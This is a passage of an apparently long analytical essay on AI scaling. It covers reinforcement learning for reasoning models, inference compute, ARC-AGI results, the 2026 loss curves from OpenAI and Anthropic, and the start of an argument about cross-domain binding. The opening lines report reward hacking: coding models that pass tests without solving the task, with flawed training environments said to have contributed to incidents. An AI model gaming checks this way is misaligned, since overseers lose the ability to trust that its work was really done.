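The method works only as well as the checker that assigns rewards. A coding model that passes the tests without solving the task gets the same reward as one that solves it. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), says the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

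### Spending compute on the answer

With the same parameters, a trained model can use very different amounts of inference compute, the compute used to answer. The simplest way to use more is a longer chain of thought. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as a 100-token reply. Developers can also run the model many times and take the most common answer, or have a second model pick the best attempt.

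OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of AIME problems with one attempt per problem. A vote among 64 attempts raised that to 83 per cent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent. For GPT-4o, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 9 to 13 per cent. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one, so extra inference compute helped little before reinforcement learning had made the right answer common.

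Inference compute helps much more when something reliable can choose between the attempts. OpenAI entered a version of o1 further trained in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points when it used a strategy to choose its 50 permitted submissions per problem, and would have averaged 156 with 50 random ones. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without a selection strategy, because the contest's grader picked out the good ones.

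The most important result for the scaling debate was a pair of charts plotting o1's AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis, one for reinforcement learning compute and the other for inference compute. The Algorithmic Bridge describes the growth as more or less linear, which on a logarithmic axis means diminishing returns, as in pretraining. OpenAI left the actual amounts of compute off the charts, so nobody outside the company could work out how much compute each additional percentage point of accuracy required.

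Nat McAleese of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and o3 as more of the same. When OpenAI released o3, it reported using another order of magnitude more compute for both training and inference, and said that performance improved with compute following the same trend as in pretraining.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Reinforcement learning does not affect the loss of a base model, so models with equal loss and different abilities make an unusually clean comparison. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses alongside the scores below, which are from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

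| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Claude's, but the same pattern holds within each family. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a given loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum.

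The profile *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic added its own benchmarks to Epoch AI's method and that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public index, which gives o3 about 147. The difference is small compared with the gain of 22 points. A more important caveat is that "everything after pretraining" covers more than reinforcement learning, including better examples for the model to imitate and, for o3, training in tool use. The table shows that pretraining loss did not produce the gain, and reinforcement learning is the most likely main cause.

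The gains were also uneven. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI reported that single-attempt accuracy rose from 60 per cent with GPT-4o to 93 with o1 in physics, from 40 to 65 in chemistry, and only from 62 to 69 in biology. I suspect biology gained less than physics because its questions depend more on factual knowledge than on long calculation.

 

Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Models still do better on work that can be checked than on work that can't. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index.

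### Whether the faster pace lasted

Progress since 2024 looks more like a change of speed than a single jump from a new method. Epoch AI found that the best index score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, against 6 a year for models without reasoning. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

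The evaluator METR uses a measure closer to practical work. It rates the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human programmer. Understanding AI reports 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The task length doubled about every six months up to o1 and about every four months from o1 to GPT-5. Over the same period, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed.

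In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in November 2026 and found that each had sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's rate was fairly constant before and after the change. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic kept that training fairly small for some months afterwards. Under either explanation, both companies have kept up their faster pace, which they would not have done if reinforcement learning had quickly stopped producing gains.

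Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how much progress continues without better pretraining. In Ivanov's formula, the index rises by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, while the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year. The first figure is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. So about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining, and the rest was associated with lower loss.

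The 19 models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The method does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it uses release date to represent everything that improved over time, including training on the output of stronger closed models. The estimate also leaves out the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to reasoning models, since all 19 were already reasoning models. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if their developers could no longer improve pretraining.

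### An S-curve with a ceiling

The most direct evidence for a ceiling comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published in October 2025. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning runs and found that a power law described them badly. An S-shaped curve did better:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

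R is the share of unseen test problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is its share before training. A is the asymptote, the score that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. With invented values of 20 per cent for R₀, 60 per cent for A, 1,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the formula gives:

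| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23.6 per cent | |
| 1,000 | 40.0 per cent | 16.4 points |
| 10,000 | 56.4 per cent | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 59.6 per cent | 3.2 points |

The first three rows fall on a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, much like the results in o1's charts. Those rows alone don't show that the improvement was nearly over.

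Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe they called ScaleRL, fitted the curve to the early part of a run, and predicted the rest. The prediction held for a model with 8 billion parameters up to 100,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a generous assumption for this kind of work, that run used about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, around a seven-hundredth of 10²⁶.

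This is saturation in the strict sense, on a stated measure, for one model and one recipe. However, the ceiling was higher for a larger model and for a run that allowed longer chains of thought. It also depended on numerical precision. When the researchers computed the network's last layer more precisely, the estimated asymptote rose from 52 to 61 per cent. A curve fitted before that correction would have shown a clear ceiling, but rounding errors would have caused much of it.

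The rise of the index since then is consistent with the S-curve, because developers kept changing the base model, the problems and the training recipe. A series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling, can look like steady progress. However, the later results are evidence against treating A as a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025), Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model reasoning ability that its base model lacks. They gave base models and their trained versions the same problems and counted how many each solved at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or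 hundreds of attempts.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the first to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5 per cent and the trained model 45. With a hundred attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of approaches it tries. If they are right, the base model limits what the training can achieve, and only better pretraining can raise that limit.

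Researchers at Nvidia replied in May 2025 with *ProRL*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps, far longer than usual, on a wider variety of tasks. On some tasks, the original model failed on every attempt and the trained one succeeded. The starting model was not an ordinary base model, because it had already been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, but the result suggests that earlier runs were too short to show what reinforcement learning can do.

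The difference between the two positions also shrinks as problems get longer. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99 per cent, the model finds the proof 37 per cent of the time. Strictly, training has only made existing abilities more reliable, but in practice the model can now find a proof it could not have found with all the computers on Earth. The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is hard to reconcile with the sceptical view that reinforcement learning adds only minor polish, though OpenAI has not said how much of the ability of the model behind it came from better pretraining. The milder claim, that reinforcement learning works only where the base model already has some ability, has held up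 well.

### Toby Ord's cost argument

Toby Ord accepted that reinforcement learning worked, and in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) he asked how much compute further gains would take. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1 and found that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Other estimates suggested that 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves a model as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. By that reckoning, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match that improvement.

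On this account, progress had seemed cheap because developers started by spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, raising the second figure to 10 increases the total by only 9 per cent. Raising it to 100 brings the total to 200. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 1,100, more than five times as much, for a gain no larger than the first. Ord thought the cheap phase was ending, since xAI had already presented Grok 4 as using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He also pointed out that a model learns little per operation from reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, even for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining provides a correction from every token.

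Ord's arithmetic is sound for a fixed method, but it rests on two unlabelled charts of one model's results on one exam. Progress did not slow in 2026 the way a reader of Ord might have expected. Developers sustained it by getting more improvement from each operation and by returning to pretraining, not by scaling up reinforcement learning a millionfold. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the return of OpenAI's pretraining gains to GPT-5.3. A company that had already made the reinforcement learning gains that took little compute would do the same. Ord may well have been right about the method, even though his argument was a poor guide to the pace of progress.

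### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for what he thought scaling would miss. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarizes his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, rather than how many skills it has. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing other puzzles should be of little use.

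For years, scaling hardly improved scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark. Models went from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the public leaderboard's $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase". OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles, which helps to explain the score but can't explain most of it, because those puzzles had been available to everyone for five years.

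The two o3 scores also show how much compute the last points required. The higher score took 172 times as much as the lower one, a little over two tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase added about 5 points. Chollet remained skeptical of scaling. Weeks later, according to The Decoder (2025), he said that someone who really understood intelligence could build AGI for a million dollars, training included. Toby Pohlen of xAI replied that DeepMind had once believed the same and that the evidence kept pointing the other way.

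Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, have since made a second and a third version, both harder than the first. The second keeps the grids but has more difficult rules. The third, from March 2026, puts the solver in small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal.

| Version | Earlier result | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5 per cent, o3 preview, December 2024 | 90.5 per cent, GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
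| ARC-AGI-2, contest | 24.03 per cent, winner in 2025 | 91.25 per cent, winner in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's software | | 62.7 per cent, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's software | 99.9 per cent, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100 per cent, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, contest | | 72.56 per cent, winner in 2026 |

On the first version, the cost fell faster than the score rose. ARC Prize put the expensive o3 run at about $4,500 a puzzle and GPT-5.2 Pro, a year later, at $11.64, nearly 400 times less. Contestants beat the second version in a single year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in the contest with open-source systems that run offline, and credits symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt to each puzzle. These small teams did not have a frontier company's budget, which somewhat supports Chollet's view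 that efficiency comes from ideas.

The model's own contribution is hardest to isolate on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000, with standard software that lets the model keep notes as it plays. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software. The 37-point difference came from the software, not from a larger model or a new architecture. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the model's successor scored 100 per cent but that users still complain of faults.

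### More compute or a new method

Both sides can cite reasoning models as evidence. These models use the transformer and improve with more compute, so they look like a success for scaling one architecture. But nobody produced them by enlarging GPT-4o. The closest attempt at that, GPT-4.5, scored below o1 on the index.

The effects of the new method and of added compute can't be cleanly separated. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 came with the new method, and the further 6.5 points from o1 to o3 came with a tenfold increase in compute. But o1 also greatly increased the compute used for reinforcement learning, which had been very small, so some of the first gain was due to compute, and OpenAI surely improved its methods before o3. As with the transformer and the LSTM, the method determined how much a given amount of compute improved performance.

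On ARC-AGI-1, four years of larger models raised scores by five points before OpenAI changed the method. This history refutes the slogan if it means that larger pretraining runs are enough, and supports it, with some reservations, if it means that the transformer can keep improving as developers add compute in new ways. Sutton's older claim holds up best, since he named search and learning as the methods that scale, and o1 combined them. He never said that buying more chips would be enough to find the right combination.

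## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Until November 2026, the leading companies had published almost no figures that outsiders could use to judge whether pretraining had stalled. On 22 November OpenAI published the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic replied with a curve for Claude. Loss falls on both curves, and OpenAI's falls much faster in 2026 than before. The curves are good evidence that pretraining loss had not reached a floor, but much weaker evidence that scale lowered it, because neither company published the compute behind each point.

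### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki published the figures to persuade AI companies to track loss and use it in shared safety standards, although he acknowledged that they also show competitors where OpenAI stands. OpenAI tested all 13 models on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Private code suits this test because a model is unlikely to have trained on copies of it from the web. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The table adds GPT-4.5 and converts each loss into perplexity and bits.

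| | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| Level at which Pachocki says groundbreaking mathematics began | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Range in which he expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 |

These small differences are averages per token, so they add up over a passage. For 100 tokens of code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 lowers the total loss by 15, so the better model gives the actual text a probability e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as high. The values in the last row fall on either side of a perplexity of 2, but there is no known reason to expect anything special at that point, and a different tokenizer would move it.

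The link between a loss of 0.76 and research mathematics comes from one company's models, and reinforcement learning was improving over the same period. Research mathematics may require a loss this low, or OpenAI may just have reached it when its other methods became good enough. Applying the reinforcement learning of 2026 to a base model with GPT-4's loss would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has published that comparison.

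The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is the kind of forecast Rushing and Gomez-Lavin had asked proponents of scaling to make. But it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss. The model has to give a probability immediately, without reasoning first. If a code comment reads "the 40th prime is 173", a reasoning model could work out the number in a few hundred tokens, but the loss measures only the probability the base model gave to 173 before any such reasoning.

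### The bend in February 2026

Cotra and Denain, in the analysis they wrote for METR with Tom Cunningham, plotted the losses against date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

before the break: loss = L\* + 0.022 × (t\* − t)

after the break: loss = L\* − 0.156 × (t − t\*)

Here t is the date in years, t\* is the date of the break and L\* is the loss at that date. The break date and the slopes are both fitted, and the fitted break is in February 2026. Loss fell 7.1 times as fast after the break as before it. The fit excludes an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

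The figure of seven is uncertain because the fit estimates four quantities from about a dozen points, only some of them after the break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on a Swedish news site, METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

The points may not be independent either. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov infers from the curves that both companies probably keep training an existing base model and release it again, so several points could come from a single original run.

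The earlier slope also averages over uneven progress. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, depending on the starting point in 2022. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for 0.08, so loss changed little in the nearly three years after GPT-4. OpenAI made that 0.08 drop in a year or less. If GPT-3.5 is dated to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, loss fell faster then than in 2026.

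Some of the fall in loss in 2026 was a return to an earlier level, since GPT-5.5 roughly matched what GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025. If the loss was about 0.79 in November 2026, as METR's slope implies, it had fallen by an average of 0.033 a year since GPT-4, 50% faster than the early trend. The 2026 fall therefore looks more like several years of delayed progress than the start of a new era.

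gw argues for almost exactly that, and complains that METR's analysis should have included it. The bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, for which OpenAI had saved up two years of research. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's largest training runs usually take three or four. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing capacity that had been growing in the meantime for a few larger runs, some of which may have overlapped.

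This is a guess from public information, as gw says, but it explains the date of the bend without a sudden discovery or AI systems speeding up the research, which would be the most obvious explanation for a sharp bend in 2026. If the guess is right, the slope should ease once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

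Neither view shows how much of the 2026 fall in loss came from compute. gw credits both bigger runs and better methods without estimating each one's share, and better training text could also account for a large part of the fall. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in a small-scale experiment that improvements in text were worth more compute than improvements in model recipes. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used for each base model, and ideally the loss of an old recipe trained with a new compute budget.

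### What could have distorted the curve

Ivanov reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact because OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code. A company that doubled the share of code in its training text could lower its loss on this sample while its models got no better, or even slightly worse, at predicting everything else.

Ivanov found a close correlation between losses on code and on web text, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Each of those losses came from a mixture of three datasets. Losses on individual datasets did not always correlate so closely, and OpenAI's curve uses only one dataset. The correlation was also measured across many developers' models, so it doesn't rule out a shift towards code by one company in one year.

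Ivanov used only text that appeared after every model's training data ended, which avoids another distortion that may affect OpenAI's sample. If that sample contains recent code, older models will do worse on it partly because the code uses software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained those models.

The tokenizer may also distort the chart, probably in the other direction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubled that for GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so the same file contains fewer of them, and each is harder to predict.

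Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5 per cent fewer tokens for this code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be an improvement of nearly 6 per cent, rather than the less than 1 per cent shown on the uncorrected chart. Part of the flat stretch would therefore be due to the tokenizer change. By a rough calculation from the trend's end points, the correction would also reduce METR's change of pace from sevenfold to between four- and fivefold. It cannot produce a bend in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again that year.

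OpenAI admits that its sample is small, but this causes less random error than it might seem to. If the surprise of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 10,000 independent tokens is typically off by 0.02, and the average over 100,000 by 0.006. The real errors would be larger, because tokens from the same file resemble each other. Every model is also tested on the same tokens, so an unusually easy sample lowers every model's loss. Noise of that size could easily account for the difference between GPT-4o's 0.904 and o3's 0.902, but hardly for a fall of over 0.1 within a year.

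Repeated use of the sample is a bigger problem. Pachocki described it as OpenAI's current main evaluation dataset, according to overfeed.news. If researchers there use it to choose between training methods, they will tend to choose methods that happen to suit it, even though no model trains on it.

The chart's horizontal axis shows the date on which OpenAI released or evaluated each model, which can be long after training. If OpenAI trains two models a year apart but holds the first back for eight months and the second for two, it releases them only six months apart, which doubles the slope between them. Shorter delays before release could therefore account for some of the apparent acceleration.

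The chart Raschka asked for, with training FLOP on the axis, would remove that problem and a more serious one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. Plotting loss against date therefore makes GPT-5 look like a step backwards, whereas plotting it against compute would put GPT-5 to the left of GPT-4.5, where a scaling law predicts a higher loss.

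Even with these doubts, loss seems to have fallen in 2026. But the doubts are good reasons not to rely on the sevenfold figure or treat 2023 to 2025 as a failed attempt to lower loss by adding compute.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in reply, running from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. Faisal explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. A model with a loss of 0.8 on tidy, repetitive code could be worse than one with a loss of 1.8 on newspaper articles.

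Converting losses from natural-log units to bits multiplies them all by 1.44. This makes both parts of OpenAI's line steeper, but one is still 7.1 times as steep as the other, and the bend stays at the same date. A change of text is harder to correct for than a change of units, because models may learn the patterns in some texts earlier than those in others.

Techkoll reports that METR updated its analysis after seeing Anthropic's curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than in earlier years, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

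Anthropic's curve is useful evidence on both of the main disputes. Anthropic, using different text, also found no floor, so the continued fall is unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's code. It also kept lowering its loss in 2024 and 2025, with broadly the same technology, while OpenAI's hardly moved. A general limit on transformers or the supply of text in those years should have affected Anthropic too, so OpenAI's plateau looks more like the result of its own choices and difficulties. The smaller bend in Anthropic's curve also fits gw's account, because a company that had not fallen behind would have had less catching up to do.

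### Less than 10²⁶ operations

On the day Anthropic published its curve, Sam McCandlish gave the best public clue to the compute behind it, saying that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations. According to backslashN, McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on a Chinese technology news site, reports that McCandlish was arguing about regulation. He said that outsiders overestimate how much compute Claude takes, that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. He also said compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

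By the estimates used earlier, 10²⁶ operations is about three times GPT-4's training compute. With DeepMind's 2022 constants, that increase would remove only about a sixth of the reducible loss. If half of the compute went into reinforcement learning, pretraining would have used at most 1.7 times GPT-4's compute, enough to remove about 7 per cent of the reducible loss. Either way, there is very little extra compute to explain most of the improvement in these models since GPT-4. The alternative explanations are better algorithms and better training text.

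However, the statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may include the most important ones. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Opus 5.5 may have too. Those could be the lowest points on the curve. He guesses that new methods in 2026 were worth a threefold increase in compute, so a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take 10²⁶. He also points out that some operations are faster than others. Recent chips do several times as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Anthropic did not specify which it was counting.

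In its assessment of Anthropic, METR said that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found at the company (quoted in dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). That judgment concerns scores on a capabilities index, not loss. dprkay suspects that it may rule out less than it seems to, because training one unusually large model could produce a jump even if Anthropic's compute were growing at the same rate as before.

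There is no comparable figure for OpenAI. Its loss could have fallen in 2026 because it finally enlarged its training runs, as gw supposes, while Anthropic's fell mostly through efficiency. The falling losses alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

### Why abilities did not bend with the loss

If lower loss brings broad new competence, a sharp acceleration in the fall of loss should coincide with one in capability scores. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching acceleration in Epoch AI's capabilities index or in a similar index of its own. The measures didn't match in earlier years either, when index scores began rising faster while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people notice, but that correlation must be poor for OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

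Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. The indexes let models write at length, so getting better at this raises scores even when the base model barely changes. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more through pretraining in 2026.

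The hypothesis fits what happened with reasoning models, but it awkwardly requires progress in using tokens to have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up, and by about the amount needed to keep the index rising in a straight line. A company might produce roughly this pattern by moving researchers and chips from work on token use to pretraining. dprkay suggests a simpler possibility, that index scores have a built-in tendency to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks.

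WeirdML, one of four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 study, offers a partial check of METR's hypothesis. It is a set of machine-learning tasks that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It was the only measure that showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts for a test that limits how much a model can gain by trying things out. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of earlier data and that the test's conditions had not been a focus of reinforcement learning. A better check would be whether progress on such tests sped up after February 2026.

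The same gap is behind the dispute over Pachocki's safety proposal. He wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it because it leaves out everything the model learns afterwards. Ivanov found that open-weight models at a fixed loss kept improving about half as fast as the frontier. A cap on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to closed models at all.

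### How much further the loss could fall

AI100, a long-running study of artificial intelligence based at Stanford University, said in its November 2026 report that scaling is reaching limits. For loss, the companies' curves suggest otherwise. A model has reached a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code, so the floor must be lower than that. The last stretch of the curve is also steeper than the one before it, whereas loss would normally fall more slowly near its floor.

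But the steepness is weak evidence of how much further the loss can fall. The table uses several possible floors for the loss on OpenAI's code, all of them invented. It is calculated as if every improvement came from extra compute and a hundredfold increase in compute halved the reducible loss, as in DeepMind's 2022 formula, which was fitted to other text and much smaller models.

| Assumed floor | Extra compute equivalent to the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 | Extra compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
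| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 70 times | 46 times |
| 0.7 | 3,400 times | impossible |

If the loss floor is 0.3, OpenAI could reach the middle of Pachocki's transformative range with one ordinary enlargement of its training run, but if the floor is 0.7, no model could ever get there, whether or not it is a transformer. Extending the trend by date is no more reliable, because loss would fall from 0.79 to 0.70 in seven months at the 2026 pace but would take four years at the earlier pace.

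AI100's conclusion could still be right about cost, since nobody outside the companies knows what each reduction in loss required. But showing a limit on scaling itself would require a period in which compute rose a lot and loss barely changed. OpenAI's flat years are the natural place to look, but they include no such period. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, and GPT-4.5, the one model OpenAI clearly enlarged, did lower the loss.

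## The argument that scaling needs binding across domains

A falling loss can hide a persistent weakness, because the loss is an average over all the text. If one token in a thousand depends on connecting facts from two different fields, and a model's loss is 5 units higher on each of those tokens because it misses the connection, the misses add only 0.005 to the average, too little to notice on either company's curve. Some critics of the single-architecture approach think general intelligence depends on connections of roughly this kind, and that enlarging a transformer will not supply them. They often call the missing ability binding, which means joining separately represented items into one structure that a system can reason about as a whole.

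### Three things that binding can mean

"Cross-domain binding" has no settled meaning. Researchers use "binding" for at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

The oldest use of "binding" in AI concerns objects. Suppose a network represents a red apple and a green pear as a list of features: red, green, apple, pear. A green apple and a red pear produce the same list. Neuroscientists call this problem the superposition catastrophe. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) use this example to explain it in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, and Frank Rosenblatt pointed out a simple form of it in 1961. The list omits more information as the number of objects grows. Five objects in five different colours allow 120 pairings, so the list omits almost 7 bits. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that vision transformers often attach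 features to the wrong object, and that nobody knows whether current models learn which features belong together.

Binding can also mean joining different kinds of input. Someone who hears a bark and sees a dog open its mouth perceives one event, and Greff and colleagues list this as cross-modal binding. Memory researchers use the term more narrowly. *Prioritizing feature bindings across space and modality in working memory* uses it for pairs of features that a person takes in through different senses, such as a colour on a screen and a shape that someone names aloud.

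Binding matters most to the scaling debate when it connects ideas from different fields. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed one group of medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another reporting that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* describes Swanson's idea that science must contain a great many pairs of literatures that are logically related but isolated from each other.

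A dog can bind the sight and sound of its owner without combining two sciences, and a text-only model might combine two sciences without ever having processed a sound. So a network that confuses coloured shapes may still be good at connecting medicine with chemistry. All three abilities require recording which items go together or which role each one plays. "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" contain the same words in different roles. Keeping track of such roles is called variable binding.

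### The argument step by step

The argument against scaling rarely appears in one piece, but its parts fit together like this:

1. As a model scales, its error within any one field falls toward a floor, so the remaining gains there are small.
2. General intelligence involves some tasks that require combining items from several fields at once.
3. Examples of such combinations are scarce, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of fields.
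4. The architecture does not supply an operation for joining items that training has not already joined.
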